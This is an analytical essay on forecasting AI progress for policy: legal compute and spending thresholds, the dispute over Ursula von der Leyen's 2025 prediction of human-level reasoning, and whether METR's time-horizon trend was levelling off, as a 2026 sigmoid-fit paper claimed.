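A threshold can also move automatically with the largest training run. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator would check every three months how much compute the largest run to date had used, and cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of that amount. They forecast that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a 90% range from 6 to 35. The number varied more in earlier years, with 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

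A threshold tied to the largest training run so far does not require anyone to forecast how fast compute will grow, and it stops rising if growth stops. But it assumes that the amount of compute needed to make a dangerous model rises with the record. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a company could train a copy of today's best model about a year and a half from now and have no duties under such a law.

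A single unusually large training run could also exempt almost everybody else. If a company or government had used all the world's AI chips for 100 days in early 2026, the run would have taken about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and raised the threshold to 5 × 10²⁷, ten times the compute of Grok 4. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which companies rarely publish.

### Counting revenue and spending

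Illinois, like California and New York, combines the compute threshold with a revenue test. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties, such as publishing basic facts about a new model. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have to publish a full safety framework and, in Illinois, pay for independent audits. The revenue test makes it easier to manage the growing number of models above the threshold, because most of the work concerns a few rich companies.

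The Frontier Act's two higher tiers count a developer's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including its affiliates' revenue and spending.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

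The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed organisation. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman who supports the bill, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to research spending spares startups from unnecessary rules.

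The bill closes one gap in the state laws by counting spending. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on development in three years and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the bill, but would avoid the heavier duties in all three states. A laboratory with no product to sell and no rich parent company would avoid the heavier duties under the bill too, however capable its models were.

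The dollar thresholds are also fixed, while AI spending is growing exponentially. Training costs, including research staff, are estimated to grow 2.4-fold a year. A company whose spending grew at that rate would go from the $1 billion tier to the $10 billion tier in about 2.6 years. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

Spending tests work well only if dangerous models remain expensive. The first model with a new capability will probably be expensive, but later models with the same capability get cheaper quickly. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips deliver 1.49 times as much computing per dollar, the cost of training a model with a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. Matching a model that cost $500 million to train would then cost about $6 million three years later, or between $0.7 million and $19 million given the uncertainty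 about algorithms. A small company could pay for that while staying far below the spending and revenue thresholds in the state laws and the Frontier Act.

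## Brussels and Washington in 2025: one leader expects human-level reasoning, others declare the trend over

In 2025 senior officials in Brussels and Washington said how fast they expected AI to improve, which legislators did not have to do to write the 10²⁶ threshold into a law. The officials' statements seemed to contradict each other. In May Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. In August two White House advisers said events had disproved predictions of a rapid take-off or of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

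### A forecast inside a budget speech

In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen used AI as an example of why the EU's way of setting its budget for seven years at a time no longer worked. She complained that the current budget came from the world of 2019 and 2020. The EU had allocated 90% of it in advance, and less than 4% was flexible. When governments negotiated that budget, she said, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year".

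Two months later, von der Leyen announced the Commission's proposal for a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034 (*Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*). The proposal would cut spending programmes from 52 to 16 and leave part of the money unallocated, according to Euronews (2025).

If official expectations about a technology can move by 24 years within one budget period, nobody should fix all of the spending until 2034 on the basis of what officials expect today. This holds whether or not the new forecast is right. The revision even counts slightly against the new date, because people who had to move their estimate by 24 years may have to move it again.

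Other EU plans depend more on what AI will be able to do. In February 2025, von der Leyen announced €50 billion for AI on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Some of the money would go to gigafactories, large computing centres for training very large models. Two of her critics, Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, point out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that the Commission's plan for AI describes the next generation of models as a leap towards AGI. They also object to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years, since data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

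But tripling in five to seven years means growth of only 17–25% a year, while the compute used to train the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. A government that expected machines to reason like people by 2026 would be unlikely to plan for such slow growth.

The February speech also included an earlier version of the forecast, that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. By May she was saying "we expect", which made the forecast the Commission's own instead of a report of other people's opinions.

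### The scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited the scientific literature and the professional knowledge of its own departments. It also named three chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montréal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

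On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, their letter had over 200 signatures. *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces part of it. The signatories called the claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the statements behind it as marketing, driven by profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They argued that the Commission damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge and fed a speculative bubble by repeating such claims.

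They also thought that it weakened the Commission as a regulator. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported this point too. Commission staff have to judge AI companies' claims about their products, which is harder once their president has endorsed the companies' predictions. This seems to me the best argument in the letter, and it would hold even if the prediction came true.

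The letter names the three executives but not Bengio. If L'Indipendente's account is right, the omission matters because the main complaint is about financial interest and Bengio doesn't run an AI company. But citing him isn't enough to support the forecast. In the safety report he led in early 2026, he and his colleagues thought AI progress might plausibly stall before 2030, so the Commission would have to show which of his statements pointed to 2026.

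The signatories work in cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Some people objected to the signatories' fields. In an online discussion that frontpage copied, one commenter listed signatories who teach history, English literature and gender studies, and admitted cherry-picking them. Another replied with a list of professors of AI and computational cognitive science, but neither list helps to judge whether the forecast was sound.

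The Commission denied predicting human-level AI for the next year. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said it had only stated that progress was faster than older forecasts suggested, and that "responsible planning is not guessing the future".

The reply is partly fair, since many of her critics took von der Leyen's "approach" to mean "reach". It also defends a flexible budget well. But she gave only one date, so most of her audience will have heard a forecast, and calling it scenario planning afterwards doesn't change that. The IEA defended its solar projections in much the same way. She could have said that estimates ranged from next year to after 2050. That would have made a stronger case for flexibility and given the scientists much less to object to.

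The letter's signatories showed that the Commission had relied on poor evidence, but they didn't show that progress was slow. No technology forecast comes with formal proof, and a government that insisted on it couldn't plan for new technology.

According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the ICCL then found that at least one link in the Commission's disclosure came from ChatGPT and complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission replied that its staff use AI under human oversight. In June 2026 it appointed a panel of 60 experts to advise on AI models and their risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). This is close to the independent advice the scientists had asked for, but the panel's job is to support the AI Act, and nothing suggests that the letter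 prompted it.

### Washington after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). The economics blog Marginal Revolution endorsed the post and copied it in full in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

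Sacks was arguing against one scenario, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes superintelligent. He observed that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking each other and that models were specialising in different things. He argued that none of this should happen during a rapid take-off. But he also praised AI's "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and said the situation could change.

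Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks's observations are good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead by August 2025, but almost no evidence of how fast the models were improving. If five companies all double their models' time horizon every seven months, and the slowest is three months behind the fastest, the leader's time horizon is always about 1.35 times the last company's (2 to the power 3/7). With a doubling time of four months, it is 1.7 times. In both cases the models look alike at any given moment, and a company with a new release can easily take the lead, while all five improve exponentially.

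The timing is also a problem. *AI 2027*, the best-known take-off scenario of that year, came from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It predicted that AI research would be automated in 2027, so the fact that this had not happened by August 2025 could not refute it.

Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent". GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI could build at the time, so it was reasonable evidence about the next year, but one release could not prove anything about the next ten. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of current AI methods, estimated at about the same time that AGI was 8 to 15 years away. The early end of that range is 2033, before the end of the EU's next budget, so even a prominent sceptic thought AGI could arrive within the period governments were already making decisions about.

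### Was progress levelling off?

The idea of a plateau (a period in which the best AI systems hardly improve) had some basis in two OpenAI releases. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, and charged developers 30 times as much for text sent to it as for text sent to GPT-4o, its usual model. Many users noticed little difference. GPT-5 then arrived more than two years after GPT-4, and the long wait had raised expectations. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus acknowledged good progress on many fronts but saw no giant leap. He noted that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored higher than GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and that OpenAI had left this comparison out of its presentation.

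That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's presentation, but it is odd evidence for a plateau, which concerns the best systems in the world. If Grok 4 was ahead of GPT-5 on some test, GPT-5's score understated how well the best systems could do on it.

A lot of the disappointment with GPT-5 had little to do with capability. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* lists a faulty router (the software that decides which version of the model answers a question), tight usage limits and changes to the model's personality that users disliked. It also argues that GPT-5 had the wrong name, because people had come to expect a much bigger model with each new number and this one was a refinement that OpenAI would previously have called something like 4.5.

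User rankings can also make progress seem to have stalled. On sites such as LMArena, people see two anonymous answers to their question and pick the better one, and the site turns their votes into a score. On the usual scale, a lead of 20 points means winning only about 53% of comparisons. A model might have a lead this small even if it is far better at difficult programming, because most people ask questions that both models can answer well.

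Measures built around difficult tasks, however, showed continued progress. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 was about a year of normal progress ahead of GPT-4.5. METR's time horizon rose 45-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, doubling every 5.3 months. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's time horizon would have been about 70 minutes instead of 3 hours.

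Progress felt slow partly because companies had released many models in between. If a 45-fold improvement arrives in six equal steps, each step is only 1.9-fold, and anyone who compares GPT-5 with the model from a few months earlier sees only the last step.

The better arguments for a slowdown concerned the future. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues at the OECD thought that reasoning training could not keep growing so much faster than total compute after 2026. They were predicting that a particular input would run short, which anyone can check later. Neither this prediction nor the separate statistical argument that METR's curve was already bending depends on how people felt about GPT-5.

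### Reasons to distrust the forecaster

The scientists mainly argued that Amodei, Huang and Altman profit when people believe that AI is about to become extremely capable. That is true, and officials should consider it when deciding how much weight to give their statements, but it is not evidence that the statements are wrong.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will pass some well-defined test next year, and an executive then predicts that it will. If the executive would say this nine times out of ten whether or not it was true, the official learns nothing from the prediction and the probability stays at 20%. If he would say it nine times out of ten when it was true and six times out of ten when it was not, the probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. A stronger bias toward predicting success brings the updated probability closer to 20%, but never below it.

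The executives also wanted people to believe different things. Fortune (2025) described a "war of words" between Huang and Amodei over the future of AI. But they share an interest in strong demand for AI, so their agreement on rapid progress is weaker evidence than agreement between people without that interest would be. They also see models before the public does. An official can't easily separate this knowledge from salesmanship, which is a good reason to ask for independent tests instead of relying on executives' statements.

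Sacks also had interests at stake. He was a technology investor, and his post presented the state of the market as good for America in its race with other countries. That is a reason to check his claims about the market, most of which held up at the time.

Failed predictions are a similar case. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, and six months later it clearly was not. On the other side, Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, and GPT-4 came out the following year. Officials should probably trust both of them a little less on dates. But neither mistake is much evidence about whether a measured trend will continue, because neither man made his prediction by extending one.

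A forecasting method's track record is relevant to judging whether a trend will continue. METR's trend line was a good forecast of GPT-5, if anything underestimating it, while OpenAI's 2018 trend line for training compute was a poor forecast. Someone deciding whether to extend a trend line can learn more from cases like these than from the reputations of the people who draw them.

### Reasons to distrust the trend

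The remaining objections are about AI itself and are harder to answer. Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own goals, and that people had to give them context, prompt them heavily and check the results. An average score also hides how uneven AI abilities are. A system may solve problems that most programmers can't, then fail at something a child can do.

Unevenness limits which tasks the trend describes, but it doesn't show that the trend is slowing. METR's time horizon rose on tasks whose success a computer can check. If such tasks make up half of a job and AI makes no progress on the other half, a person will still have to do that other half, even if AI does the first perfectly. An official who wants to know what will happen to that job needs evidence about the second half, which extending METR's line cannot provide.

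A related problem is the gap between test scores and useful work. METR itself found in 2025 that AI agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it was, because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was generally poor. METR therefore thought that automatically scored benchmarks might overestimate how well agents perform in practice, as Transformer noted in the same article that defended GPT-5.

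The gap between benchmark results and real work matters more for a forecast if it is growing. By Ramez Naam's calculation, estimates from benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI's agents in real work, a difference of about five doublings. If that factor stays constant, practical ability grows as fast as benchmark results but lags behind them by 35 months (at seven months per doubling) or 20 months (at four). The delay would be very useful to a government, but progress would not have plateaued. If the gap doubles every year, a time horizon that grows 3.3-fold a year on the benchmark grows only about 1.6-fold in practice, and plans based on the benchmark will be badly wrong.

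I don't know of any measurement that settles which of these is happening. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks doubled between March and October 2026, which suggests practical ability is rising quickly but doesn't show whether the gap is closing.

Adoption is slower still, which is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. The paper separates inventing new methods from building products, and both from using those products and reorganising work around them. Each happens at its own speed. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, and a better motor would not have sped that up much. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore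 expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities improve quickly.

The AI Futures Project replied the same year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing mainly that some uses of AI don't have to wait for institutions. Employees start using chatbots whether or not their employer has a plan, and AI companies can use a new model for their own research as soon as it exists. If that speeds up the research, capabilities may change enormously before hospitals finish drafting their guidelines.

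Both sides seem right about different things. Slow adoption matters a great deal to a finance ministry estimating 2030 tax revenue, and much less to a security agency. But slow adoption is not a reason for either to expect capability to level off.

### What a plateau does to the people who warned

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, described a different danger in 2024. If progress pauses, people who warned about powerful AI look foolish and lose influence, while the resources for the next advance keep building up. When progress resumes, it may do so suddenly, after governments have stopped listening to those people.

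The size of this effect depends on how much computing power and research accumulate during the pause. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at that rate through a two-year plateau, a company that then found a better method could apply it with roughly six times as much computing power as before. Researchers would also have had two more years to look for such a method.

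Investors, however, would also react to a real plateau. Raising money for data centres would become harder, and chips lose their value within a few years, so resources would build up only if investors were more patient than politicians. That could easily happen for a year or two, since data centres already under construction usually get finished, but it would be surprising over a decade.

Because capabilities kept rising, the events of August 2025 tested only the political half of the argument. Transformer warned at the time that policymakers might take GPT-5's poor reception as proof of a slowdown and see less urgency in preparing for much more capable AI. Krishnan's post shows that the concern was justified, since one badly managed release was enough for a White House adviser to announce that the warnings had failed.

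People who warn about rapid AI progress can partly protect themselves by saying what they expect and by when. Someone who says only that AGI is "imminent" makes it easy for others to dismiss the claim after the first disappointing product.

### How the two readings look after 2026

By the summer of 2026, neither Brussels nor Washington sounded as though it expected AI progress to plateau. In June, after a G7 session on AI, von der Leyen said that the technology was developing exponentially (Şeker, *AB'den ABD'ye yapay zeka alanında daha yakın işbirliği çağrısı*, 2026). Four days earlier, the US government had barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using two of Anthropic's newest models. Ten months before that, Sacks had written that "Oppenheimer has left the building". In September, von der Leyen called for developers to pace their most advanced models (Euronews, *EU's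 von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

Officials' statements are weak evidence about AI, but the measurements moved in the same direction. An official who extended METR's trend line from GPT-5's time horizon of three hours would have expected about 13 hours by November 2026 with a seven-month doubling time, or 40 hours with a four-month one. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, though this is second-hand and uncertain. If it is roughly right, simple extrapolation did much better than assuming the trend was over.

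Sacks's narrower claim held up better than Krishnan's. The 2026 results don't show one company leaving all the others behind. But if METR is right that AI-assisted research caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a mild form of the process Sacks had dismissed, still far from the runaway version he described, began about two months after his post.

And von der Leyen? It is impossible to say whether she was right, because "human reasoning" can mean so many things.

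| What "human reasoning" might mean | Result | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| Solving competition problems as well as the best students | An OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics | Yes, a year early |
| Completing software tasks that take a skilled person a week, half the time | Reported for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 | Yes, if the report is accurate |
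| Completing research tasks of two to four hours without help | 46% of them at OpenAI in October 2026 | Not reliably |
| Designing new AI tests that experts find useful | METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful in November 2026 | No |

The word "approach" makes the forecast even harder to judge. Even if they agreed on every number in the table, a supporter could say that 46% is approaching human performance, and a critic could say that a system that fails more than half the time is nowhere near it.

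She could have made the same case for a flexible budget with a claim that people could check. For example, she might have said that in 2022 the best AI systems managed software tasks of about 30 seconds, and that by the end of 2026 she expected them to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed that mark in February 2026, nine months after her speech. People could still have disputed this, because the lower end of that model's wide confidence interval was well short of a working day.

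## METR's time-horizon curve and the claim that it was levelling off

By 2026, much of the argument about whether AI progress was exponential was about one chart, METR's plot of time horizons against release dates. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors were searching it for signs that the boom was speeding up or tapering off. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve had already passed its turning point, and they gave a date, which makes their claim unusually easy to test.

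### How METR makes the curve

The original chart used 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes a person about an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. One of the eight-hour tasks is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies.

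METR hired skilled programmers and timed them on these tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, METR estimated the length.

Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

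probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, leaving σ(0), which is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the factor is five, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

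Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR trusts the slope more than any single point because the errors in different models' horizons tend to be in the same direction. If the one-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the line without changing its slope much.

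*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical review of the chart, points out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. The method therefore does not assume the exponential growth that METR found.

### A turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a sigmoid:

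horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂),

where γ is the ceiling and the two δs set how steep the curve is and when it turns. METR had reported that its own sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future. The Wharton fit put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

A second model supplies a reason for the slowdown. It splits a system's ability into a base part, which comes from its ordinary training, and a reasoning part:

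horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning each follow a separate sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for systems without reasoning training. Because the model multiplies the two, growth in one can replace growth in the other. If base ability triples the horizon every year until 2024 and reasoning training does so from then on, the horizon keeps tripling and the total alone doesn't reveal the change. In the fitted version, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

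Ge and colleagues also prove that if several such technologies arrive at regular intervals, their product grows rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point, and then levels off. In the proof, growth slows a little each time one of the technologies levels off. METR, however, had found that growth sped up, with a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024 alone, compared with 207 days for the whole period. The fitted model can match that speed-up because its two parts can differ in steepness, but the theorem does not predict it.

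Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's horizons, so a lower value means a closer fit.

| Curve | What the fitting minimised or maximised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Minimised squared error in the horizon | 27 |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | Maximised the likelihood of the task results | 204 |
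| METR's exponential | Minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | Maximised the likelihood of the task results | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Maximised the likelihood of the task results | 2,875 |

The paper says that it is not trying to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. It also acknowledges that it scored every curve on the same data used to fit it. But the abstract makes a stronger claim, that the data "does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons", and this is probably the claim that most people who heard about the paper will have heard.

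### Why the two fits are not comparable

The single sigmoid beats METR's exponential by a factor of 12 in the table, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising the error in the last column. METR fitted its exponential on a logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that their models have more parameters to adjust.

Because the horizons range from seconds to hours, it matters greatly whether a curve's errors are measured in minutes or in logarithms. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds. A curve that gives it 2 minutes is wrong by a factor of 60, but the squared error in minutes is only about 4. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes. A curve that is 10% too high for GPT-5 has a squared error of about 188, almost 50 times as much. In logarithms, the squared error for GPT-2 is about 1,800 times the one for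 GPT-5.

A fit to the horizon itself therefore depends mostly on the newest models. Because the early models hardly affect the result, such a fit is a poor way to find out whether growth has slowed since 2019, though it could be reasonable for someone who wants to predict the next model's horizon to within an hour.

### The ceiling behind the date

Ge and colleagues gave the date of the inflection point but not the ceiling. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the date allows a rough estimate. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's original figures as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4. Ge and colleagues date these models to 16 April and 9 July 2025. A straight line between them passes through about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

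This also makes it possible to check the curve against older models. A logistic curve with that ceiling and the slope between o3 and GPT-5 implies that the horizon doubled every three months in the early years. It puts GPT-4 at about 20 seconds instead of 4 minutes, and GPT-2 at about a fifth of a millisecond instead of 2 seconds. No human can do any task in a fifth of a millisecond, but this misfit barely raises the mean squared error.

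METR had already measured a time horizon above the ceiling when the Wharton paper appeared. It had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker on 19 December 2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview from early January, gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, 40% above the ceiling on METR's original scale. The paper's list of models does not include Claude Opus 4.5.

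Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, has a measured horizon of about 12 hours, 3.5 times the implied ceiling. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. Scaling up the ceiling in the same proportion gives about 4.5 hours. The lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, slightly above the adjusted ceiling.

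The two-part model predicted no slowdown until the summer, so neither measurement could refute it. But it also implies a ceiling on the horizon. Reasoning is at half its maximum when it passes its inflection point, so if base ability has nearly levelled off by then, the horizon has less than one doubling left. If the horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5's original figure, it reaches about 6 hours in June 2026, so the ceiling is at most about 12 hours, or 16 on the newer tasks. If the reported horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra is right, that ceiling was too low as well.

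None of this refutes the paper's more interesting claim, that growth depends on new breakthroughs. Reasoning training provided much of the progress in 2025, and nobody can guarantee that something else will follow it. But the claim fits almost any result, because if the horizon keeps growing, a defender can say that another breakthrough must have arrived. To test it, somebody would have to specify in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how far the horizon can rise without one.

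### All exponentials become sigmoids

Sceptics of AI forecasts often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, and the Wharton paper became a favourite example in the argument over this claim. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander put the paper first in his list of premature announcements that an exponential trend was levelling off, ahead of the solar forecasts.

The slogan is true, but it doesn't specify when the curve will level off or how high the ceiling is. Suppose the horizon is one work week and the ceiling is 1,000 times higher, at about 20 years of work. The horizon could double nine times before it reached half the ceiling, which would take roughly three years at one doubling every four months. A government that had relied on the slogan would be unprepared for that growth, even though the curve would be a perfect sigmoid.

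Samuel Hammond criticized the paper on different grounds in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). He called it an amusing case of "exponential blindness", people's habit of underestimating the pace of AI. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked it by releasing new models on the day the preprint came out.

Hammond was right about the outcome, but the release of Opus 4.6 did not itself measure the model's time horizon. METR published its first figure for the model on 20 February, three days before his essay. His diagnosis of the three researchers' mistake doesn't fit very well either. They wrote down and plotted an exponential before choosing another curve, so they had not mistaken an exponential for a straight line. They were also extrapolating, and their mistake was to trust a fit that depended on a handful of recent models.

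### Why early measurements cannot settle it

METR's data don't rule out a ceiling either. The S-curve in the first section, which has a ceiling of 1,000, is at 91 when the exponential reaches 100. When the exponential reaches 999, the S-curve is at 500, its inflection point, and is still only one doubling behind. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 covers a 13-fold range, so a single measurement that imprecise wouldn't show that a curve was already halfway to its ceiling.

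The slope is easier to measure than the level, but it doesn't give much warning. On a logistic curve, the growth rate on a logarithmic scale is

original growth rate × (1 − level / ceiling).

At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than at the start, so a doubling time of 4 months has risen to about 4.4. METR's original interval for the doubling time was about 19% either way, which would hide the change. At half the ceiling, the doubling time is 8 months. That slowdown should be visible after several new models, but by then the time horizon can double only once more before reaching the ceiling.

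METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and the fitted ceiling would be very unstable. These are good reasons to leave the logistic curve off the chart, but they aren't evidence that the ceiling is far away. An official who reads the straight line as such evidence is making the Wharton mistake in reverse.

### Tests that do help

A forecast earns more trust if it predicts later measurements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, describes a test that fits the trend line only to models released before coding agents took off, then compares it with later models. It also warns that passing this test cannot show that the trend will continue. The table makes a similar comparison, adding the Wharton sigmoid and a February measurement to the earlier comparison that started from GPT-5's three-hour time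 horizon.

| Date | Wharton sigmoid | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Under 4.5 hours | 5.4 hours | 8.5 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| November 2026 | Under 4.5 hours | 13 hours | 40 hours | About a work week |

In February, METR's original seven-month line did only slightly better than the sigmoid. It was too low by a factor of 2.2, and the sigmoid by at least 2.7, so people who treated Opus 4.6 as a triumph for the old trend line were overstating its success. If the second-hand figure is right, the difference was much clearer by November, when the seven-month line was too low by a factor of 3 and the sigmoid by about 9.

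The original paper also forecast a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. About two more doublings from 40 hours in November 2026 would reach that level, by about July 2027 at the recently reported pace or early 2028 at the old one. If the 40-hour figure is right, the trend is ahead of even the early end of the forecast range.

A second check is to compare measures with different weaknesses. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source software, and also found exponential growth, with a doubling time of only about 70 days. It suspected that the doubling time was shorter than on its own tasks partly because the time estimates for the easier repairs were too low. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus noted that Claude Mythos Preview, whose METR score alarmed many people in May 2026, was not far off the earlier trend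 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore be specific to programming or to METR's tasks, but neither measure supports the claim of a plateau.

These measures still share a weakness, because all of them use tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's records of its own research avoid that problem. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, alongside the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Drawing METR's type of curve through each pair of figures gives these horizons:

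| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data, although October's happens to match the 16 minutes that Naam calculated. On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon barely changed. On METR's own tasks, the two have grown at almost the same rate.

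This may explain why people draw opposite conclusions from OpenAI's data. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening every month, and at 80% reliability he seems to be right. At 50%, OpenAI's agents have improved nearly as fast on real work as on the benchmark. A company that can check every result and discard the bad ones will benefit from the progress at 50%, but one that needs the work to be right most of the time has seen much less improvement.

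The third check is whether the person predicting a ceiling can explain what causes it. Ge and colleagues do better than most people who use the sigmoid slogan. They argue that base ability stopped improving quickly because larger models became too expensive, and that reasoning training is new and will level off like other young technologies. But they assumed the shape of both curves, and they say openly that this guarantees a plateau in their model unless there are new breakthroughs. Evidence for the mechanism would have to come from elsewhere, such as data showing that each increase in reasoning training produced smaller gains.

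### What the chart could still measure in 2026

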